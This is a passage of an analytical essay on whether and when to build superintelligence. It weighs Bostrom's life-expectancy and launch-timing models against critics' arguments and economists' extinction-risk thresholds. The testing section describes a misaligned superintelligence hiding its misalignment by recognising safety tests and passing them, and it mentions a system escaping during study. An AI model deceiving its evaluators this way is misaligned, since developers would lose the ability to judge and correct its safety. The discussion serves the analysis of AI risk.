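| Future people too, with a 0.1% risk every century | 8 trillion | 8 million |
| Future people too, with a 5% chance of Bostrom's future | 500 trillion | 500 million |
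| Future people too, with Bostrom's future certain | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |

Thorstad's argument seems right about anyone who expects the risk to stay high forever, but many people who fear superintelligence think that this one transition is unusually dangerous and that life could be much safer afterwards. If they expect a benign superintelligence to provide that safety, however, they have a reason to want one built eventually, and their disagreement with the companies is about when and how carefully to build it.

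### Leaving future people out

Häggström sees much merit in longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, but he has come to regard it as "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. He sees no need to debate the lives of people a million years from now when AI may kill everyone by 2030. Another problem is that on Bostrom's most expansive estimates of the future population, which include settling other galaxies, even the 10⁻³⁰ risk that Häggström would accept would mean trillions of expected deaths.

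There is also a political reason to count only people alive today. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that the longtermist case goes too far, since it would require governments to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for people alive today. Democratic governments cannot act on that. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to the present population, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

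Leaving out future people weakens the argument against building superintelligence. Eight billion deaths clearly outweigh the benefit of a better chatbot, but they may not outweigh a cure for aging, because the same eight billion people will otherwise die anyway, most of them within decades. If only the living count, a large enough benefit to them can outweigh a very high risk of extinction. In Bostrom's simplest 2026 model, which considers only existing people, building superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the extinction probability is below 97%. If future people also counted, a risk anywhere near that high would be very hard to defend while waiting could still reduce it.

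Häggström objected to Bostrom's counting only people alive today, saying that he himself cares about future generations. He had earlier recommended leaving future people out of the argument to keep it simple, but he never denied that they mattered, so his objection is consistent with that advice. But the simpler argument worked only as long as nobody claimed that people alive today had an enormous amount to gain.

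Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue for the person-affecting stance, which counts only existing people, as the correct one. He suggested that it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", where each moral view gets influence according to how plausible it is. Multiplying the number of future lives by the probability that the impersonal view, which also counts future people, is right would give a different result. Even at a probability of 0.1%, that would leave 10¹³ future lives to consider, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. A parliament prevents a view from winning just because its numbers are larger, but it doesn't settle how much influence future people should have. Bostrom had planned to analyze the impersonal perspective as well, but he warned in the introduction he posted with the paper that this work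 might never get done.

Future generations can also count through the wishes of people alive now. Häggström criticizes Bostrom's model for leaving out such wishes, and the participants who told Coleman and colleagues about a duty to future generations evidently have them. A parent might refuse a gamble that offered a thousand more years of life if losing it meant that no grandchildren would ever be born. Counting that preference would lower the risk that the living should accept, even if 10¹⁶ possible people were given no weight of their own. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the living hold the preference compared with their wish to go on living.

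## What would be gained if it went well

Premise 3 is that the gains from building superintelligence soon do not make up for the risk. Bostrom disputes this by pointing out that disease, aging and other causes already kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does.

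Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of the AI companies often make. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the day itself, but if it succeeds the patient gains many healthy years. A patient might reasonably accept a 10% risk of death on those terms, even though it would be mad for a healthy person to take the same risk in a game for no good reason.

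### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could restore everyone to the health of a 20-year-old and keep them there. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in developed countries. If the death rate stayed at that level forever, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

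If the launch kills everyone with probability p, the average person can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At exactly 97%, each person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. That is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

Suppose superintelligence cured many diseases but could not stop aging, and so added only 20 years of life. The condition becomes (1 − p) × 60 > 40, and the break-even risk falls to 33%. That is still well above the median estimates of extinction risk in the surveys.

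Bostrom also accounts for life getting better as well as longer by weighting the years before and after the launch for quality. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk for a 20-year gain would rise from 33% to 67%. For a 1,400-year life it would rise only from 97% to 98.6%, because it is already close to 100%.

Most people would not think a life of 1,400 years was 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, though the bet is even if every year counts equally. He therefore tries a model in which extra years are worth less the more a person already has. Using a curve from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would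 accept at most a 40% risk of death for it and would refuse the coin flip. The same curve lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93% for a 1,400-year life, and from 33% to 26% for a 20-year gain. Even people who would accept only a 10% risk to double their remaining years would, on a curve of this type, accept a 42% risk for 1,400 years.

The answer changes if the value of extra years stops growing altogether. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy, so later years add little. He suspects people find this plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want to go on living. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health, more than two thirds said they would give up a month at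 most.

Impatience has a larger effect than diminishing returns. If people care 3% less about each successive year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 40 years then count as 18 and the 1,400 years as 33, and the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. More than half of Bostrom's headline threshold depends on giving full weight to years that are mostly centuries away. He accounts separately for the chance of dying before then, so the 3% represents only caring less about one's own distant future. Some philosophers think that is irrational, but people often behave that way.

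### Old and young, rich and poor

People differ widely around the average of 40 years. If superintelligence added 20 years to the lives of both an 80-year-old with 10 years left and a 20-year-old with 60, the older person would break even at a 67% risk of extinction and the younger one at 25%. A launch with a 40% risk would raise the first person's life expectancy and lower the second's. If both could live for 1,400 years, the thresholds would be 99% and 96%, and the two would hardly disagree about whether to launch, though waiting would still be less risky for the younger one.

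Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. The case for an early launch is stronger if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend. The average person in a poor country is younger than the average person in a rich country but still has fewer years left, so the younger populations of poor countries do not give their people more reason to wait.

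An obvious reply is that old people have already had their share of life, while children could lose nearly all of theirs. Bostrom asks us to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single available dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim because she has lived for fewer years so far. But both patients would die at the same age without the drug, while the reply is usually about people who die at very different ages, so the example is less decisive than it looks. Bostrom accepts that total lifespan may matter, but notes that today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. If recent trends continue in rich countries, the people with the shortest total lives will be those who are now around 80.

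Old people may not want superintelligence built, even if it would raise their life expectancy. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky objects that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom lets p stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader used this to construct a case in which launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. At today's population, 7.76 billion people would die so that 240 million could benefit. A person who did not know which group they would be in could expect 42 more years, just as in the original gamble, so the two have the same value in the go/no-go model.

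The reader thought nearly everyone would find this deal monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because the 240 million survivors of the deal could rebuild, like the survivors of Parfit's 99% war.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. The model ignores, for example, how the years are distributed among people. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. He noted that a lottery would give everyone equal chances but leave them with radically unequal lives.

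The point about inequality is a good one, because in the deal a small group profits from everyone else's deaths, while in the gamble people live or die together. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing when the head of an AI company is deciding, since that person would be launching the system, not just letting someone else do it. The reader also answered that Bostrom's more elaborate models have the same problem. In one of them, the best policy for a system that starts with a 50% risk is to launch it when the risk has fallen to 32%. In that model, launching at that point is no worse than killing about 2.5 billion people for certain.

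### Wanting more than a long life

Heart patients usually think about their families as well as their own survival. Bostrom expects such concerns to roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake. This seems plausible, but it covers only people's concern for the lifespans of others who are already alive.

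Another reader objected that people also want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought concern for humanity's survival called for a separate analysis. Readers then argued about how strong that concern is. Some cited falling birth rates and the slow response to climate change as signs that people care mainly about the living. Bostrom added that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

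The critic seems right, and even moderate concern for humanity's survival can change the result. Suppose someone values that survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life. For a launch that adds 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − p) × (60 + 100) > 40 + 100, and the break-even risk falls from 33% to 12.5%. For a 1,400-year life, it falls only to 91%. If they valued humanity's survival at 1,000 years instead, the break-even risks would be 2% and 57%.

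Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's risks. He imagines asking them what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and expects most to find even 1% absurd. He calls it paternalism to gamble with their lives on the assumption that they are confused about what they really want. His prediction is only a guess, and a terminally ill person might answer differently from a healthy one. Still, Bostrom's model needs some evidence about what people want, since a patient's wishes normally count when doctors decide whether to operate.

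Bostrom's paper covers only one moral view, the person-affecting one, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause" and worries that Bostrom could disown the conclusions as mere calculations while policymakers took them literally. When other critics complained about the restriction, Bostrom replied that several of his earlier papers had focused on the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. He thought it was normal and healthy for philosophers to work out what follows from one position at a time.

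That is a reasonable defense of the calculations, but it works less well for the surgery comparison, which Bostrom presents as the right way to think about superintelligence in general. Everyone now alive has a fatal condition, but humanity does not, because people have children who outlive them. For someone who cares about both, a closer comparison is an operation that could also kill the patient's whole family.

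### Other ways to live longer

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people must choose between building superintelligence now and never having its benefits. He would be glad to see it built eventually, once people know how to do it safely. In the meantime, researchers could pursue gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI systems for medicine. People who die before a cure arrives could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later doctors could revive them.

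Part of this disagreement is about how large p is. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save. If p is above 97%, Bostrom's simplest model also implies that it shouldn't be built. At lower risks, the other treatments would have to be very promising to change the result. If people had a 20% chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence, they could expect 312 years on average, and the break-even risk would fall to 78%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%.

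Bostrom is doubtful about the alternatives. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve a brain well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for them. Research on aging has been slow, and new treatments need long clinical trials before they can affect death rates worldwide. He agrees that a real breakthrough against aging would be a reason to wait much longer for superintelligence. A critic complained that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates the probability of such a breakthrough. This is a serious gap, because the surgery comparison depends on there being no safer treatment.

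### Whether 1,400 years is a fair assumption

Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, and perhaps make backup copies of people's minds. But it could be too high, because a cure for aging may be impossible or may reach only the rich. Suppose that, if humanity survives the launch, the average person has just a 10% chance of getting such a cure and otherwise lives the usual 40 years. The average is then 176 years, and the break-even risk is 77%. With a 1% chance of a cure, the break-even risk falls to 25%.

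A 1,400-year life also depends on the world staying safe for that long. If humanity still faced the 20% extinction risk per century from Thorstad's example, even people who never aged would live only about 340 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 89%. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to reduce such dangers, so he would probably reject that assumption.

These doubts about the length of life leave the threshold high. A bigger problem is that the model has no outcome worse than death. One reader feared that a few powerful people might align superintelligence with their own wishes and dominate everyone else forever. Another answered that nobody would have an economic reason to keep people in servitude once machines did everything better, though that would not stop anyone who enjoyed cruelty or dominance. A miserable life of 1,400 years would be a huge loss. If it were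 as bad as the hoped-for life is good, a 1% chance of it would cancel out a 1% chance of the good outcome. Nobody knows how likely such a future is, but even a small chance could matter.

### Growth as well as longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like and then switch it off. Every year it runs, consumption grows by 10%, but there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the 1% for illustration.

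As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need for more wealth, so at some point they should switch the AI off. That point comes when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, a ratio of 10 in this case. Economists value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average person there consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth about 6 years of consumption.

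How long the value of a year of life takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how much people benefit from additional wealth. Under logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, reaching 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, during which the cumulative extinction risk reaches 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. On these assumptions, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

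Jones gets a very different answer if extra wealth loses its value faster. The parameter γ measures how fast, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's well-being is now 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. The value of a year of life reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, once consumption has risen by 57%, so people should run the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, that ratio would be 5, which is already below 6, and Americans should never switch the AI on under any of these utility functions.

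Poorer people would accept more risk. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and would accept the 2% yearly risk for 10% growth. This supports Bostrom's claim that the poor have more reason to gamble, but the calculation assumes that the gains from growth would reach them.

The first model leaves out the growth people could have without such an AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. This shortens the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15 in the case where it matters most, but the change is modest in most other cases.

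Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start and is closer to Bostrom's. People decide once whether to adopt the AI, and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even if the AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because of the ceiling on well-being.

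Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than extra wealth does. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra wealth has rapidly diminishing value, but a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI, because the two are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience, in addition to the 1% chance of dying. Halving the death rate therefore cuts the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That alone would justify a risk of 25%, even without any growth.

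When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if the AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that counting future people strengthens the case against building superintelligence. But Jones compares adopting the AI with never adopting it. If later generations could still develop it safely, they would lose very little from a refusal to adopt it now and everything from extinction.

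Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. The reader used the same equivalence against Bostrom. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and says that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

### Why economists' thresholds differ so much

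Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026. They assume that AI takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, unless it is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. They discount the future by 3% a year. They find that under logarithmic utility, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 45%. At γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) At γ = 2 it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

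Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes people rich for a while and then certainly kills them all. Under logarithmic utility, the bargain is worth taking if extinction comes at least 42 years after the takeover. At γ = 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years.

Growiec and Prettner's figures differ from Jones's mostly because they assume people are already better off. Jones chooses his utility function to match the observed value of a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a bare subsistence level, at which life is worth no more than death. Their published limits imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption, and greater wealth would add almost nothing. Hardly anyone behaves as if that were true, so Jones's limits seem more credible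 for Americans. Growiec and Prettner also leave out longer life, the gain that matters most to Bostrom and has the greatest effect in Jones's model.

Growiec and Prettner's results for logarithmic utility may still help predict what will happen. They expect a few company heads and political leaders to make the decision, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. If so, leaders may accept a gamble that most of the people affected would refuse.

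All these models treat the world without the new AI as free from extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can help people find protections sooner and make them rich enough to spend more on safety. The rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is therefore usually above zero, and may be high. This supports Bostrom's point that standing still is dangerous too. But the argument concerns technology in general, and would not justify a particular technology that added more danger than it removed.

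The break-even risks below compare building superintelligence, or a similarly powerful AI, with never building it. In the rows on wealth, a higher γ means extra consumption loses value faster.

| Model | What people gain if they survive | Further assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | All years count equally | 97% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Extra years have diminishing value | 93% |
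| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | Each year is twice as good | 67% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | All years count equally | 33% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the death rate | γ = 2 | 29% |
| Jones | 10% growth | γ close to 1 | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | γ = 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth | γ = 3 | 1.9% |
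| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 30% growth | γ = 1 | 45% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 30% growth | γ = 1.5 | 0.28% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 30% growth | γ = 2 | 0.001% |

If the extinction probability is 10%, building is the better choice in every row where people live longer, but the worse choice in every row where they only get richer and γ is 1.5 or more. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to defend against someone who hopes for wealth than against someone who expects a cure for aging.

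## Build now, later or never

The break-even risks so far come from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, but few people in this debate want it never built. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban of unlimited length, seem to favor building it eventually. If research can make a later launch safer, then to be justified, an early launch has to be better than a later one, not just better than never launching.

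Suppose launching superintelligence today had a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give people 1,400 years of life. They would live 1,120 years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched it, so by this measure launching today is far better than never launching. Waiting could be better still if the risk would fall to 7% within ten years, since most people alive today would survive to take the better odds. Whether they should wait depends on how quickly the risk falls and how many of them would die in the meantime.

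### The best time to launch

In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch, so they live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁, or 1/1,400. The extinction probability starts at p₀ and shrinks as safety research continues, so a launch after t years kills everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

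With a launch after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest when the delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

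If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The formula compares deaths from waiting with deaths from launching. At a 50% risk, another year of research lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so only about 1.25% of people miss a long life because of the delay, and waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, another year of research lowers it by just 1 point, while about 2.25% of people miss a long life because of the delay, so launching is better.

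If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%, whatever it was at the start. An initial risk of 20% reaches that level in eight months, and an initial risk of 50% takes a little over nine years. The table shows the best wait for other combinations of initial risk and yearly progress.

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
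|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who recreated it spotted the error.)

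The best launch date is furthest away when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for very little gain in safety. With no progress at all, waiting has no benefit, and the highest acceptable risk is again 97%, as in the go/no-go model. Häggström is appalled that some of Bostrom's cases favor an immediate launch at a 95% risk, but in this basic version of the model that happens only when safety research achieves nothing.

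### Too many deaths

The model's death rate is much too high for the next few decades. In a population of eight billion, 1/40 a year means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. The model uses one constant rate for a whole lifetime, but most real people have a low risk of dying for decades and a high one in old age. The constant rate makes even a short delay look very harmful.

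Bostrom does not rerun this model with the actual death rate, but his formula allows it. If 0.75% of people die each year, which is close to the real figure, the best wait for an initial risk of 20% rises from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. For an initial risk of 50%, the best wait rises from nine years to 20. The ten-year wait in the opening example also becomes better than launching at once, which gives an average of 1,120 years. Waiting gives 1,023 years at Bostrom's death rate and 1,218 at the lower one.

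A constant annual death rate of 0.75% errs in the other direction, since it means people would live another 133 years on average. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and the decision to stop waiting depends on the rate at that point. If it had risen to 1%, the best wait with a starting risk of 20% would be between eight and nine years, and the risk at launch would be about 8%. On these assumptions, a realistic wait is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

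The correction matters less to people who are impatient and expect a much better life, because they want to hurry mainly to start that life sooner. Bostrom finds that caring 3% less about each successive year lengthens the wait at a 20% risk from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, impatience becomes a reason to hurry, and it is best to launch at once. With the death rate corrected down to 0.75%, these people would still wait only about two and a half years and would accept a risk of 15%.

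### Giving up some life expectancy

Waiting somewhat longer than the formula's optimum lowers life expectancy surprisingly little. At an initial risk of 20%, even with Bostrom's high death rate, waiting five years instead of the optimal eight months lowers life expectancy by about 2% and cuts the extinction risk at launch from 19% to 12%.

A reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. The best wait in this case rose from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table, though the sacrifice would achieve nothing without safety progress. So the argument for an early launch depends on people being willing to give up almost none of their life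 expectancy for humanity's survival.

### Pausing with the system in hand

Safety progress may not be steady. Bostrom expects it to be moderate until someone has a system capable of becoming superintelligence, because until then researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. After that, they could study the system itself, run it under restrictions and use its abilities in their work. He therefore distinguishes a first phase, before such a system exists, from a second, in which developers have one but hold back from deploying it at scale.

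In his examples, research in the second phase starts at a rate that would remove 70% of the risk in a year, but keeps this up for less than four months. It then removes 25% over the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. If a system were available today with a 20% risk, and progress slowed to 5% a year, the best pause would be those 16 months, and the risk at launch would be about 10%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would be the same, and the risk at launch would be 26%. With a starting risk of 80% or more, the best pause would be just over six years.

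These lengths mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom chose. The best pauses tend to end exactly when he assumes research slows down, after about four months, 16 months or six years. Nobody can measure these rates until such a system exists.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system and then be ready to slow down before deploying it. In many of his examples, speeding up the first phase is best. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, the risk today is 20%, and research removes 5% of that risk a year until then. The best plan in the model is to get the system immediately and pause for 16 months before deploying it. People would get the benefits four and a half years sooner than if developers waited the five years and then paused for the recommended nine months, but the risk would be about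 one percentage point higher.

That looks worthwhile, but the result depends on the burst of progress. If research went no faster once the system existed, the same plan would add nearly four points. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch, but a system powerful enough to be worth studying might escape during the study, or someone might steal it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a gradual spread through the economy, though he thinks the same trade-offs would apply.

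The advice also depends on some developer being able to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months. In his example, a four-month pause would lower a 20% risk to 14%, and lowering it to 10% would take another year, during which rivals would have to stop as well. If every company hurries to the point where it should pause, they are likely to get there close together, with little lead to use.

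### Testing before launch

Developers will not know how dangerous their system is. In Bostrom's model of testing, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If a system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% risk, passing a test raises the chance that it has the lower risk from 50% to 64%, and failing reduces that chance to 17%.

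With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In the example where tests lower the risk most, they reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and double the average pause to three years. In another, they shorten the pause by two years but raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points, because developers launch sooner when a system passes. Even with tests, the average risk at launch ranges from 4% to 21% across the eight examples.

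Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if leaders are willing to act on the results. A worse problem is that the system might cheat. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably hide its misalignment, and he thinks research on present systems supports this. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 99% risk fails nearly every test. A system that was just as dangerous but recognized the tests could pass them all, and each pass would wrongly increase its developers' confidence in it.

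### If future generations count

On the impersonal view, there is little reason to hurry. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

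Häggström writes that the 2026 paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Yet its main idea was already in Bostrom's 2003 essay, which said that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people must still be alive when the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff.

The figure of ten million years is based on the assumption that humanity is safe while it waits. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom mentions an earlier model of the trade-off between this background risk and the risk of launching. If an aligned superintelligence would remove the background risk and safety progress cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch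 is when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. That takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20% and 38 years from 50%. People who count future generations should therefore launch eventually, after waiting decades rather than millions of years.

### A year for a percentage point

One critic on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, objected to an implication of counting only people alive today. Roughly 1% of them die each year, so they should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than one percentage point. The critic argued that people who kept applying this rule would accept a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress, which would leave humanity with a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a century.

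Another commenter replied that the decision about superintelligence comes only once. Delay does harm now because people are dying of old age, but once superintelligence had cured aging, people who expected to live for a thousand years would have no reason to take another such gamble. The commenter knew of hardly any other choice that risked human survival for much longer lives.

The reply seems right, provided the launch ends the danger. If the launch only began a series of ever more powerful systems, each with its own risk and promised cures, the critic's calculation would apply.

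The rule is also slightly too strict about delay. One percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, while 62 million people die in an ordinary year, so a year's delay is more than worthwhile if it removes a full point. If the risk is high, a much smaller reduction is enough, because many of the people who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. At a 50% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about 0.4 points.

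The commenter who defended the rule still thought a delay of about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably make sense even if only the living counted, especially if people could use weaker AI under their control to reduce deaths in the meantime. The commenter saw about a 7% chance that the world would do nearly as much about the risk as this view requires. People can therefore disagree about whether future generations count and still agree that companies are developing AI too fast.

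### How a pause could go wrong

The models so far assume that people can simply choose the launch date. In reality, companies or governments would have to carry out a pause, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help more. This is a good reason to save a short pause for a late stage of development. But inspections and treaties take years to set up, and developers may recognize the right moment only after it has passed. Governments could prepare for a pause now without starting one.

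A pause could also push the work elsewhere. If only the more careful companies stop, a less careful one may build superintelligence first, and the probability of extinction could rise. If a government exempts its military, development may become more secret and more focused on weapons. Bostrom accepts that an international agreement with inspections would answer part of this objection. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. Someone might still cheat, but a secret project would have to do without those data centers, and it could raise the total risk only if it progressed far enough to build something dangerous.

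Bostrom warns that even a pause everyone respects could be dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, developers could make a sudden jump when it resumes, and society would have no experience with the systems in between. In the worst case, ordinary home computers would become powerful enough to run superintelligence, and nobody could control it. Yudkowsky and Soares want their ban to cover the computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms. That would go a long way toward preventing these outcomes, but it would require much more intrusive enforcement, and Bostrom also fears that a strong enough global enforcement system could lead to totalitarian rule.

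Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares the decision to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge are unlikely to be very old or very sick, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but thinks the danger is greater if a single country or an international body is in control.

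Suppose a pause would lower the extinction risk from building superintelligence from 20% to 10%. On Bostrom's figures for lifespan, and leaving aside deaths during the wait, the pause raises life expectancy as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. Negotiators could reduce that chance by fixing an end date, so that extending the pause would take a new agreement. They could also agree to end the pause once the risk fell to a set level, but they would have to agree on how to measure it. For people who also care about future generations, a permanent pause is a much smaller loss than extinction, because people could still change their minds.

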